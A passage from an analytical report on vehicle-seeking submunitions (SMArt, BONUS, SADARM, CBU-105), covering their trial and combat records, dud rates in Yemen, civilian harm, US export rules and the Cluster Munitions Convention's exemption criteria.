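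The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the 12 per cent false-alarm rate also applies over empty ground, where the true rate could be higher or lower. A submunition stops searching once it finds a target, so most of those in the trial never scanned their whole area and had less opportunity to give a false alarm. If detections and false alarms occurred throughout the search in the ratio seen in the trial, a submunition that scanned its whole area over empty ground would give a false alarm about 25 per cent of the time. With one submunition in five over a target, about 60 per cent of the shots would then be false. However, wrecks or decoys near the targets may have caused the false alarms in the trial, in which case empty countryside would cause fewer. The sample was also small, and three false alarms in 25 are compatible with a true rate as low as 3 per cent, which would reduce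 the share of false shots from 44 per cent to 16.

The trial also predates the laser that profiles objects, so today's BONUS should do better. How much better depends on what went wrong in 2002. If warm ground caused the false alarms, the laser should remove most of them, since flat ground has no height, but it would help less with wrecks.

Counting false alarms also does not measure harm. A slug fired into an empty field wastes a 20,000-euro submunition but probably hurts nobody. If the submunition fires at a civilian lorry that fits the target profile, its sensors have worked as designed, and a trial of this sort might record the shot as a detection.

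### SADARM: good tests, bad tests and a war

The United States began work on the same idea earlier and had much more trouble with it. SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor) was also a 155-millimetre shell with two submunitions that came down on parachutes, and the Army wanted it mainly to destroy enemy self-propelled guns. *Army Acquisition* (1993), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that SADARM had failed the Army's reliability standards and was almost seven years behind schedule.

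Results in controlled tests then improved. In 1994 the Army fired 13 shells at about 15 kilometres, and 11 of their 26 submunitions hit. In 1996 nine shells produced eight hits at 18 kilometres. In 1997 four of 11 shells failed to release their submunitions, and one of the four fell 6 kilometres short.

In August 1998, soldiers in Alaska fired 120 SADARM shells at real vehicles 19.4 kilometres away and did not get the required number of kills. *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, a report on that year by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, called the weapon "not operationally effective". One reason was that the submunitions often failed. At about 18 kilometres, only 11 of 25 worked, which is 44 per cent against a required 80 per cent. Another reason was the wind. In earlier tests, engineers had aimed using wind measurements from the target area, which gunners in a war will not have. The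 soldiers in Alaska had to rely on weather data from near the guns, and wind carried some submunitions away from the targets.

DOT&E accepted that a working SADARM submunition over a target could find and destroy it in a variety of conditions. The Army nevertheless stopped buying SADARM in fiscal year 2000, a decision Jenzen-Jones attributes largely to poor reliability and high cost.

The US Army still had a few hundred SADARM shells, and the 3rd Infantry Division took some to Iraq in 2003. Two of the division's artillery officers wrote in Field Artillery (2003), the US Army's professional bulletin for gunners, that the division had fired 108 of them and recorded 48 vehicle kills. Commanders liked the shell enough to ask for it instead of massed artillery against stationary vehicles. The division's after-action report called it "more lethal than originally thought".

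Each shell carries two submunitions, so the 48 kills came from 216 submunitions, a rate of about 22 per cent. The gunners fired at one or several stationary vehicles, using two to four shells (four to eight submunitions) each time, so the other 78 per cent should not be read as a failure rate. Against a single vehicle, even a perfect weapon could achieve at most one kill per four submunitions, or 25 per cent. A rate of 22 per cent is therefore close to the maximum if most missions were against single vehicles, but mediocre if most were against groups.

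Both numbers in the fraction are uncertain. Two months later Field Artillery (2003) put the number of shells at more than 120, and Dullum gives 121, which would lower the rate to about 20 per cent. Dullum also points out that nobody has explained how the Army counted the 48, whether two hits on one vehicle counted twice, or whether every hit destroyed its target. The officers did not report what happened to the other submunitions, so the number that fired at the wrong thing is unknown. Some will have hit vehicles that were already burning, some will have destroyed themselves, and at least one lay unexploded until a Human Rights Watch researcher photographed it.

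### Ukraine since 2022

In October 2021, Jenzen-Jones wrote that neither SMArt nor BONUS had been used in combat. That changed within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That summer, many drone videos showed explosions above Russian vehicles followed by strikes on their roofs. Ukraine's 43rd Artillery Brigade later showed its German-made howitzers firing SMArt near Soledar, in eastern Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian artillerymen use SMArt 155 rounds in Soledar area*. Germany has said that it supplied 18,500 155 mm shells, but not how many were SMArt. It had bought only about 9,000 SMArt shells for its own army, between 2000 and 2003, and in late 2022 it agreed to spend 97.4 million euros to restart production of the electronics.

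One of the best-documented strikes took place in July 2024 near the village of Robotyne, in the Zaporizhzhia region. According to Militarnyi, a reconnaissance drone found a Russian T-90M tank 8 kilometres behind the front, where it was probably firing from cover. Gunners then fired a BONUS shell. Both submunitions hit the roof of the turret, and the tank caught fire. A person had found and identified the tank and chosen where to aim before the shell was fired, so the submunitions only had to locate a target already known to be there.

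In February 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Starts Using Swedish 155 BONUS Smart Shells via UAVs* reported that a Ukrainian team had used a new delivery method, dropping a BONUS shell from a heavy drone over a Russian Buk air defence vehicle. The submunition deployed, found the vehicle and hit its roof. Russian radars can trace a shell fired from a howitzer back to the gun, so using a drone spares the howitzer crew that risk. The report rests on one video and a post on X by the military commentator John Spencer, so it shows that the method can work, but not how often Ukrainian crews use it or how often it fails.

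The same limitation applies to all the footage, because soldiers publish strikes that succeed. A brigade has little reason to post a video of a submunition that found nothing and blew itself up over a field, or of one that hit a farmer's lorry. As with Trophy's total of 5,400 interceptions, the number of attempts is missing. The hits are also hard to attribute to a particular weapon. The Armourer's Bench, a website about military equipment, found most of the videos too blurred to tell BONUS from SMArt, although BONUS submunitions fall on wings and SMArt submunitions under a parachute.

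Physical remains are better evidence of which shell was used. People photographed a SMArt ballute and parachute near Kreminna in March 2023, and the dud from Donetsk carried French markings. But a parachute on the ground shows only that a shell opened there, and a dud is one failure out of an unknown number of submunitions. Calculating a success rate would require Ukrainian artillery firing records and an inspection of the ground under each shell, most of it behind Russian lines.

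### What else is in the search area

SMArt and BONUS can tell a tank from a car much more easily than a military lorry from a civilian one. Dullum, who thinks highly of SMArt's sensors, states that it will accept as a target any vehicle that resembles a military one in size, temperature and structure. He says BONUS can tell vehicles that are still fit to fight from damaged or burning ones and from decoys. Jenzen-Jones writes that recent models are better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, but that most existing ones can do so only to a limited extent. A large excavator or a loaded timber lorry could be mistaken for a military vehicle, depending on the limits the engineers set, which the manufacturers keep secret.

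The profile also does not show whose tank it is. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured some of the other's. Jenzen-Jones reports that Russia's latest searching submunitions can work with an identification system for friendly vehicles, but he describes nothing similar on SMArt or BONUS. American gunners in Iraq dealt with this problem by requiring special care when firing SADARM within 2 kilometres of friendly troops, compared with 600 metres for other howitzer shells.

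Whoever chooses the target area therefore has to avoid civilian vehicles, because the sensors cannot. If a tank column stops in a village, no setting on the gun will make the submunitions ignore a fire engine or grain lorry parked beside it.

Gunners must also consider an area larger than the search area. Suppose that a shell may open up to 100 metres from the intended point (an invented figure). A submunition that searches a circle 100 metres in radius could then attack anything within 200 metres of the aiming point. That is four times the search area, or about 12.5 hectares. Wind and the second submunition, which searches its own circle, can enlarge the area further. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the user must assess the whole area before firing. A commander with a drone overhead can do so reasonably well for the moment of firing. But a car can drive more than half a kilometre in the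 next minute, and nobody can update the shell if one enters the area.

Civilians are arguably still better off when gunners use these shells. Jenzen-Jones points out that the alternative usually involves more explosive, since gunners who cannot hit a tank directly have to saturate the ground around it. Two to four searching shells may replace dozens of ordinary ones, whose fragments hit whoever is there. SMArt and BONUS do not target people on foot, although someone standing beside the target may still be hurt. Searching shells are the better option for civilians when the gunners know that a tank is there, but this becomes doubtful when they only suspect it, because without these shells they might not have fired at all.

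General Dynamics promotes that second use, recommending SMArt for targets with "large target location errors", meaning the gunners do not know exactly where the target is. This is the weapon's main military advantage, but in these cases fewer submunitions have a target below them and the user knows least about what else is there. Dropping the shell from a drone could reduce both problems, because a crew that watches a vehicle until release avoids the shell's long flight and can look for buses while it waits.

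## The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon: claimed reliability and the evidence from Yemen

The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American bomb dropped from aircraft, carries 40 searching submunitions, compared with two in a SMArt or BONUS shell. Its maker, Textron Systems, said that fewer than 1 per cent of the submunitions would be left as duds. Because of that figure, the United States sold the bomb abroad when it exported no other cluster munition. A Saudi-led coalition then used it in Yemen in 2015 and 2016. Photographs from Yemen show warheads that never left their canisters, but a failure rate is hard to derive from these images.

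### Ten canisters, forty warheads

The bomb's tail kit corrects for wind on the way down and, according to Jenzen-Jones, brings half of all bombs within 26 metres of the aiming point. The casing then splits, and a gas bag pushes out ten canisters, the front five just before the rear five. Each canister hangs from a parachute until it reaches a set height, where it drops the parachute and swings out its four warheads, which Textron calls Skeets. A rocket motor spins and lifts the canister, which throws the Skeets outwards. Each Skeet searches its own patch of ground with infrared and laser sensors and fires if it detects something that matches a vehicle. One bomb covers about 150 by 365 metres, or 5.5 hectares, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

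A Skeet weighs 3.4 kilograms. Its charge forms one large copper penetrator, meant for the vehicle, and a ring of 16 smaller ones that do more damage to unarmoured vehicles and people nearby. The sensors cannot detect a person, and a Textron spokesman said the weapons "are not intended to target human beings at all". But Textron's engineers added the smaller penetrators partly to hit people near the target, and one bomb can throw 640 of them.

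A confidential source told Jenzen-Jones that the canister must spin at the correct rate before it can release its four Skeets, and that each Skeet must then spin to arm. So if a canister fails and crashes intact, its Skeets have not armed.

A Skeet that finds no target should blow itself up 8 seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground. If neither happens, its battery runs down, leaving it "inert within minutes" of landing, according to Textron.

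### Kirkuk, April 2003

The United States first used the bomb in combat during the invasion of Iraq. An American and Kurdish force advancing on the northern city of Kirkuk met armoured vehicles, artillery, trucks and troops spread along a four-kilometre ridge. Senior Master Sergeant John Knight, who was directing air strikes for the ground force, asked for 16 CBU-105s among other weapons. He said they "destroyed more enemy, and took out more enemy vehicles" than 16 ordinary bombs could have, guided or unguided, and that it took five minutes.

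Knight was there and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but it was Textron that published his praise, in 2006, and a company would not publish the views of disappointed controllers. The 16 bombs carried 640 Skeets. Knight's account doesn't give the number of vehicles they destroyed, the number of Skeets that found nothing to attack, or the number left on the ridge afterwards. Human Rights Watch says that the bomb was used in Iraq, apparently on a very limited scale, and that multiple failures there cast doubt on its claimed reliability. The two accounts are compatible, because an air controller judges whether the enemy has stopped fighting, while duds have to be counted by someone else on the ground.

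### The 1 per cent standard

Textron's website, as quoted in an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2016), claimed "greater than 99.6 percent reliability", verified by the US government in combat and in more than 600 operational tests. The strength of this evidence depends on what counted as a test. If each of 600 tests covered a single Skeet, the claim would mean at most two failures, a result that a weapon with a true dud rate of 1 per cent would achieve about one time in 16. If each test covered a whole bomb of 40 Skeets, the sample was 24,000 Skeets, and the figure would be well supported for the conditions on the range.

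The 1 per cent limit mattered because, since December 2007, American export law has allowed the transfer of a cluster munition only if its submunitions, "after arming", leave no more than 1 per cent unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". The buyer must also agree to use it only against clearly defined military targets, and never where civilians are known to be present or normally live. In 2008 the Pentagon adopted the same limit for its own use of cluster munitions after 2018. In 2011 the Pentagon's arms sales agency said in its guidance that the Sensor Fuzed Weapon was the only cluster munition that met the export standard.

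Each bomb carries 40 Skeets, so the rule's limit of 1 per cent allowed an average of two duds in every five bombs. In August 2013, when each bomb cost about 360,000 dollars, the Pentagon signed a contract with Textron for 1,300 of them for Saudi Arabia. Those bombs would carry 52,000 Skeets and could leave 520 duds without exceeding the limit.

Cluster munitions also tend to fail less often in tests than in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) reports that some makers of the cluster munitions in American stocks claim failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while mine clearers have often reported rates of 10 to 30 per cent, five or six times as high. If the Skeet's claimed rate of 0.4 per cent rose by the same factor, the real rate would be 2 to 2.4 per cent, and the bomb would not meet the standard.

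That comparison is probably unfair to the Skeet in one respect. Mud and vegetation cause many duds among ordinary bomblets because their fuzes need a hard landing, whereas a Skeet is supposed to explode in the air. Other causes on the Congressional Research Service's list do apply to the Skeet, including the delivery method, the munition's age, air temperature and damage during release, which could affect the parachutes, rockets and moving parts inside each canister. Age is an unlikely explanation in Yemen, since the casing from the last attack that Human Rights Watch documented was made in July 2012 and was less than four years old.

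### What people found in Yemen

In March 2015, Saudi Arabia and its allies began an air campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that had taken over much of northern Yemen. Human Rights Watch published evidence from five CBU-105 attacks in February 2016 and from a sixth in May (Human Rights Watch, 2016). The organisation was not neutral, since it co-founded the coalition that campaigns against cluster munitions, but its evidence consists of photographs of identifiable parts, visits to some of the sites, and named witnesses.

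| Date | Place | Remains | People hurt during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2015 | Al-Shaaf, Saada | Video only, showing parachutes and explosions | None reported |
| 27 April 2015 | Al-Amar, Saada | A canister with four Skeets attached, several empty or partly empty | At least two civilians |
| 21 May 2015 | Sanhan, near Sanaa | A canister with four Skeets attached; a guard reported at least 20 unexploded Skeets | Ten guards, by the same guard's account |
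| 29 June 2015 | Harf Sofian, Amran | An empty canister | None reported |
| 12 December 2015 | Al-Hayma, Hodaida | Parts of the bomb, a canister and a parachute | A woman and two children |
| 15 February 2016 | Cement factory quarry, Amran | Three canisters with eight Skeets attached, one loose Skeet, two empty canisters | None |

The worst documented injuries came from Skeets that did explode. At al-Hayma, the coalition attacked a Red Sea port that Houthi forces partly occupied, 1.5 kilometres from a fishing village. Muhammad Ahmad, watching from a hill, saw about 20 parachutes open over the port and another 20 a few minutes later, which the wind then carried towards the village. One munition hit a house and sent metal through the room. Doctors amputated Aziza Ahmad Ahdab's lower right leg, and her four-year-old daughter was wounded. Another munition wounded a 15-year-old boy in the abdomen.

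Wind alone is unlikely to explain this. Ahmad said that the canisters in the first group released their explosives less than a minute after the parachutes appeared. If the second group took as long, it would have needed a storm-force wind of about 25 metres per second to drift 1.5 kilometres. Unless he misjudged the time, the second group probably opened well away from the port, which would mean that the pilot or the bomb's guidance put it in the wrong place.

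It is also unclear why the Skeets fired. They may have identified something in the village as a vehicle, or they may have found no target and destroyed themselves as designed, about 15 metres above the houses.

Human Rights Watch found no damaged or destroyed armoured vehicles at any of the sites. Brigadier General Ahmed Asiri, the coalition's spokesman, told CNN that the coalition had used the bomb only once, in Hajja governorate in April 2015, "against vehicles". People in that area had told Human Rights Watch that cluster munitions hit a military truck carrying a family on a mountain road that summer. This is hearsay, and nobody has confirmed which weapon was used. If it was a CBU-105, the Skeet may have worked as designed, since its sensors cannot identify who is in a truck.

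### How many failed?

A canister with all four Skeets still attached holds one tenth of a bomb's load, so that bomb had a failure rate of at least 10 per cent. Such finds do not establish the failure rate of all the bombs dropped, because nobody outside the coalition knows how many there were. Bombs that worked perfectly are also less likely to be reported, since an empty canister in a field gives people less reason to call a journalist or a human rights researcher.

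The finds at three of the sites allow a rough calculation of local rates. At al-Amar a resident saw about 40 parachutes, which suggests four bombs. At Sanhan a photographer counted 11 canisters, so there were at least two bombs. The five canisters at Amran could have come from one bomb.

| Site | Bombs assumed | Skeets carried | Reported unexploded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Amar | 4 | 160 | 4 to 6 | 2.5–4% |
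| Sanhan | 2 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Amran | 1 | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |

Every number in the table is uncertain. Each canister uses a small parachute before its main one, so the al-Amar witness may have seen two bombs instead of four, which would double the share of Skeets left unexploded. The figure of 20 at Sanhan comes from one guard, who returned a week after the attack, and the photographs confirm only four. More than the minimum number of bombs may have fallen at Sanhan and Amran, which would lower the shares, and some unexploded Skeets may not have been found, which would raise them. Still, these three attacks very probably left far more than 1 per cent of their Skeets unexploded.

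The failure rate across the whole war may still have been within 1 per cent. Photographs and the quarry workers' pictures show at least 17 failed Skeets (four at al-Amar, four at Sanhan and nine at Amran). For 17 to be 1 per cent, the coalition would have had to drop 1,700 Skeets, or about 43 bombs, with no other failures anywhere. Using the guard's figure of 20 for Sanhan instead of four raises the total to about 83 bombs. Saudi Arabia had ordered 1,300, so either number is possible. But Textron's figure is easiest to defend if the coalition dropped many more bombs than it admitted, because the single attack Asiri described is unlikely to have used 43.

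The wording of the export rule complicates the comparison further, because it covers only duds "after arming". Eight of the nine Skeets at Amran were still attached to their canisters, and if those eight had never armed, they would not count. The dud rate for that bomb would then be one in the 32 released, or about 3 per cent, if the loose Skeet had armed, and zero if it had not. Counting all nine as duds gives 22.5 per cent of the bomb's 40 Skeets. Human Rights Watch counted a failure to release as a failure of the weapon, which is the sensible reading for anyone who has to clear nine explosive charges from a path used by quarry workers. Textron could have argued that the rule does not cover Skeets that never armed.

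### Unarmed, or armed and failed

The distinction also affects how dangerous a dud is to handle. An ordinary bomblet arms as it falls and should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a kick or a tug may set it off. A Skeet that never armed has not gone through the steps that would allow it to fire, so moving it should be much less dangerous. One that armed and then failed is dangerous until its battery runs down, which should take minutes. Jenzen-Jones writes that safety modes like these do not make leftover submunitions inherently safe, but do minimise the chance that handling or disturbing one will set it off. Human Rights Watch's general description of duds as acting like landmines is a poor fit for a Skeet in an intact canister.

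The casualties it recorded are consistent with Jenzen-Jones's view, since all the injuries it attributed to CBU-105s happened during the attacks. In Hajja governorate, by contrast, American-made M26 rockets with ordinary bomblets killed and wounded people when they landed and wounded three more afterwards, according to a Human Rights Watch briefing note.

Three findings fit the reassuring account less well. Two of the canisters at Amran had each released two Skeets and kept two. They had gone through at least part of the sequence, so the state of the remaining Skeets is less certain than if it had never started. The resident of al-Amar who counted the parachutes also heard about 15 small explosions over the next two hours, although Skeets should fire or destroy themselves within seconds and go dead within minutes. The sounds may have come from other strikes, since coalition aircraft attacked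 a nearby military complex dozens of times that day, but if they were Skeets, the safety modes did not work as described. At Sanhan, military engineers blew up the Skeets near the compound's gate and left the rest.

A dead Skeet still contains its explosive, and a person who finds one cannot tell whether it armed. One Yemeni man quoted by The World (2015) went to see what the parachutes had dropped. He did not know what the objects were, but thought it important to keep them away from children who might play with them.

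### The replies, and the halt of 2016

Textron's spokesman, David Sylvestre, responded to the reports from Yemen by saying, "We're not in the plane dropping the bomb", and added that nobody was supposed to drop it too close to civilians. That is a fair answer to the injuries at al-Hayma, but it does not explain why some Skeets stayed in their canisters. In September 2016 he told AFP that the bomb was smart, reliable and in full compliance with American policy and law (AFP, *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production*, 2016). Steve Goose, the arms director of Human Rights Watch, conceded on Democracy Now! that these weapons "perhaps have a lower failure rate" than some other cluster munitions, but argued that they still posed unacceptable dangers to civilians. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions bans the CBU-105.

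The US government said little in public at first, but in May 2016 a senior Pentagon official admitted a mistake in a letter to Senator Patrick Leahy. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a country profile from the research arm of the campaigns against both weapons, describes the error. The 2012 sales agreement bound Saudi Arabia not to use the bomb where civilians were known to be present, but omitted the rest of the phrase required by law, "or in areas normally inhabited by civilians". The Saudi government had therefore never made the broader promise, which would have ruled out using the bomb on a village whether or not the pilot knew that anyone was at home.

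On 27 May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers of the bomb to Saudi Arabia. It cited reports that the coalition had used the bomb in or near civilian areas, not the dud rate. The contract for the 1,300 bombs required delivery by December 2015, so the suspension may have held back very few, though Human Rights Watch could not establish whether all of them had arrived. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that in June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against putting a similar ban into law.

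Textron announced on 30 August that it would stop making the bomb. In its filing to the US financial regulator, Textron (2016), the company gave reduced orders as the reason. Inside Defense reported that the company also said sales depended on foreign customers and on approval from the government and Congress, which the "current political environment" had made difficult to obtain. Campaigners credited the treaty and their own pressure. The two explanations overlap, because a weapon that needs political approval for every sale loses orders when it becomes politically embarrassing. Deliveries continued after the announcement, and Textron's chief executive told investors in July 2017 that the company had completed the last one (Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*).

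### Stocks and policy since

The United States kept its own Sensor Fuzed Weapons. The last detailed public count, from 2004, lists 3,099 of them, which would carry about 124,000 Skeets. They were a tiny part of an arsenal of 5.5 million cluster munitions, but under the 2008 policy they would have been almost the only ones American forces could use after 2018. In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped that deadline, and commanders may now use older, less reliable types in an emergency. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force is keeping its cluster weapons to deter a war in Korea, and gradually replacing them with bombs that scatter fragments and contain no explosive submunitions.

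The 2017 policy, which is still in force according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), also changed what counts as reliable. A new cluster munition can qualify if no more than 1 per cent of its warheads fail "once properly dispensed", which leaves out any that get stuck in a canister. It can also qualify with no measured failure rate if each warhead has a battery that it needs to fire, an electronic self-destruct mechanism, and a way of deactivating within 15 minutes, and if handling cannot set off an unarmed one. Those are roughly the features that Textron advertised on the Skeet. The evidence from Yemen suggests that they reduce the danger of duds, but having them is no evidence that a weapon will release its warheads.

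The Army has since bought searching submunitions from abroad, paying $209 million for 3,676 BONUS shells between 2019 and 2021. Its largest recent order is for a different kind of cluster munition, an artillery shell with nine submunitions that burst into tungsten fragments. The Pentagon signed that contract, worth up to $829.1 million, with the Israeli state-owned company Tomer in September 2025. In December the Pentagon began looking for American factories able to make 30,000 a year, according to Basmaci and Chappell in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*.

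The export rule is still in force, but presidents can override it, and Joe Biden did so at least seven times to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Other countries also still have CBU-105s. Besides Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the United States agreed to sell the bomb to India, which planned to buy 510, and to South Korea, Taiwan, Oman and Singapore.

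## The Convention on Cluster Munitions: which searching submunitions are banned

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the CBU-105 but permits SMArt 155 and BONUS, although all three release submunitions that search for vehicles and fire without human approval. 107 governments adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008. A state that joins promises never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy its stocks and clear contaminated land.

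The convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions "each weighing less than 20 kilograms". The definition excludes munitions that dispense flares, smoke or chaff, those that produce electrical effects, and those designed only for air defence. Article 2(2)(c) contains a separate exemption for searching submunitions.

### Five conditions, all of them required

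A munition qualifies for that exemption only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Under the treaty, a self-destruction mechanism must work automatically and be separate from the mechanism that normally sets off the munition. Self-deactivation means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly. The requirement for an electronic self-destruction mechanism is stricter than it looks because, according to Jenzen-Jones, most searching submunitions have a pyrotechnic one and only some have an electronic one as well.

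Jenzen-Jones applied the definition to five weapons. The last two in the table fail.

| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Single target | Electronic self-destruction | Electronic self-deactivation | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| BONUS | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| SADARM | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
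| CBU-105 | **40** | **3.4 kg** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D | **15** | 17.3 kg | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Banned |

The CBU-105 has too many submunitions, and they are too light. The Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D certainly has too many, and nobody has confirmed that its submunitions deactivate themselves.

Textron did not regard the Skeets as submunitions. On that view, only the bomb's ten canisters would count, which is still one more than the exemption allows. But each canister weighs 29 kilograms, above the treaty's 20-kilogram limit for submunitions, so the bomb would arguably not be a cluster munition at all. Jenzen-Jones rejects this reading because a Skeet fits the treaty's definition of an explosive submunition, and he considers each canister a cluster munition in its own right.

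His "yes" for the Skeet under the single-target condition is generous because, as he notes, a Skeet throws several penetrators and may hit several targets.

### The same submunition in another carrier

The treaty applies its test to the whole munition, so whether a submunition is lawful can depend on its carrier. The clearest example is the Russian SPBE, short for "self-guided submunition". Bazalt developed it in the 1980s for the RBK-500, a 500-kilogram bomb meant to attack several armoured vehicles at once. The submunitions descend by parachute, as SMArt's do. The first model had infrared sensors, which the SPBE-D improved, and the SPBE-K added radar. According to its developer, the SPBE-K also has an electronic feature that makes it safe if it does not fire. In October 2015, someone in Syria photographed an SPBE-series submunition that had failed to function.

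Russia also puts five SPBE-D submunitions in a 300-millimetre artillery rocket. Jenzen-Jones concludes that the treaty would permit the rocket. It meets the limits on number and weight, but in his assessment of the bomb he notes that the submunitions' self-deactivation feature is unconfirmed. The bomb is banned either way because it carries 15 submunitions, but the rocket is permitted only if they have the feature. If they do, three rockets may lawfully deliver the same 15 submunitions that are banned in a single bomb.

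BONUS submunitions are lawful in a shell, but an aircraft bomb with ten of them would be banned. The makers of SMArt have fitted four of its submunitions into a rocket, which is within the limit. A CBU-105 canister dropped by itself would carry only four Skeets, but each is 0.6 kilograms too light. If Textron had made the Skeet slightly heavier than 4 kilograms, the canister could have been lawful, but the full bomb would still have been banned because it carries 40.

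### How the exemption came about

Norway called for a separate treaty in November 2006, after Israel had used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon. In February 2007, 46 countries meeting in Oslo agreed to ban, by the end of 2008, cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording made it possible to argue that some cluster munitions did not cause such harm.

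France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were especially active in a loose group, mostly US allies, that called itself "like-minded". Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, writes that a major worry for them was that the ban would cover weapons with target-detecting submunitions, which they owned or hoped to buy. Many developing countries, including some with unexploded bomblets in their fields, wanted no exemptions. The organisers nicknamed them the "teetotallers", and Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon were prominent among them. The United States, Russia and China stayed away from the talks.

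At a conference in Vienna in December 2007, several like-minded governments argued that because the ICRC had called for a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, accurate and reliable ones should be acceptable. The ICRC answered that the phrase described the faults of virtually every cluster munition used until then and was not meant as a test for exemptions.

A study presented at the same conference examined the M85, a bomblet that some of these governments owned and that came in a version with a self-destruct feature. The researchers combined Norwegian test data with ground surveys in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the M85 in 2006. By Borrie's account, they showed comprehensively that the feature did not make the weapon acceptable. This made it very hard to argue that self-destruction alone should earn an exemption. Proposals to exempt weapons based on their sensors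 or small number of submunitions did not win wide agreement either, but the draft treaty left paragraph 2(c) open for a possible exemption.

Negotiators settled the definition of a cluster munition in Dublin in May 2008. Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador, ran these talks and let the ICRC and campaigners attend. According to *Unacceptable Harm*, a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), he asked governments that wanted an exemption to justify it in humanitarian terms, and asked those that opposed any exemption what harm a weapon with the proposed features had caused or would cause. Colin King, a former British army explosives expert, gave technical assessments.

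MacKay's question to the teetotallers favoured the new weapons because nobody had yet fired SMArt or BONUS in combat, so they had no victims. American forces had fired only about a hundred SADARM shells. The lack of recorded harm was therefore weak evidence of how these weapons would behave in a war.

By the Thursday of the first week, MacKay had a text with four conditions. It had no weight limits, because delegations had hardly discussed them and some seemed confused about their purpose. This alarmed France, which wanted a ceiling that would keep its APACHE runway-attack weapon outside the ban. In the second week, Norway again proposed both a floor and a ceiling, with a written explanation, and both went into the treaty.

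The campaigners quarrelled over the result. The Cluster Munition Coalition had hung a huge banner demanding "NO exceptions", and some members thought its negotiators had conceded too much. The negotiators believed that refusing to discuss exemptions would have left the drafting to governments that wanted broader ones. During the talks they had argued that a cluster munition is defined by spreading explosive force across an area, a definition that covered nearly every weapon under discussion but not SMArt. The final text banned the M85 and almost every other weapon with submunitions that the participating states owned, which was more than the negotiators had hoped for.

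Textron had also followed the talks closely and sent people to brief researchers and campaigners. It maintained that the CBU-105's sensors and back-up safety features avoided the humanitarian problems of cluster munitions, but the convention's limits on the number and weight of submunitions still put the bomb under the ban.

### Are the number and weight limits arbitrary?

Jenzen-Jones quotes critics of the treaty, who object that neither limit "can be shown to avoid indiscriminate area effects" or to reduce the danger from unexploded submunitions. He thinks the electronic safety features do most to reduce that danger. One possible reply, based on the campaigners' argument about explosive force, is that fewer submunitions affect less ground.

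The reply fails if "affect" means "search". Two BONUS submunitions can search up to 6.4 hectares if their search circles do not overlap, while a whole CBU-105 covers about 5.5 hectares. A lawful carrier with nine SMArt submunitions could search more than 31 hectares. A civilian lorry anywhere in that area could be mistaken for a target, and the limit on the number of submunitions does very little to reduce that risk.

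The limit works better if "affect" means "hit", because a BONUS shell can cause at most two explosions, while a CBU-105 can cause 40. The limit also reduces the number of duds per munition. If a hypothetical 5 per cent of submunitions failed, a CBU-105 would leave two duds on average, and BONUS shells would leave one for every ten fired. So the objection is wrong about a single munition.

The treaty sets no limit per attack, however, so an army can use as many munitions as it likes. Twenty BONUS shells carry the same 40 submunitions as one bomb. At the prices given earlier, the shells would cost about 800,000 euros and the bomb 360,000 dollars. The limit per munition therefore makes it more expensive to cover an area this way but doesn't prevent it. Jenzen-Jones adds that splitting the load among more munitions creates more chances for inaccurate delivery or a mistake by the crew.

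Ten looks like a convenient round number. Any limit from "fewer than six" to "fewer than fifteen" would classify the five weapons in the table and the Russian rocket the same way. The weapons that the negotiators mainly wanted to abolish held far more submunitions. States in the treaty have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, an average of 120 each.

The 4-kilogram minimum weight is harder to defend. Once a munition is limited to nine submunitions, making each of them heavier does not reduce the area they hit. The minimum might keep out small, cheap bomblets with poor electronics, but the treaty already has two conditions on electronics. None of the five weapons is banned only because of the minimum weight, though a CBU-105 canister dropped by itself would be.

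The 20-kilogram ceiling is the most obvious product of bargaining. The convention does not ban a munition that scatters 25-kilogram charges, however many it carries and even if the charges have no sensors or self-destruct mechanisms. An unexploded charge of that size is hardly safer for whoever finds it than an unexploded Skeet.

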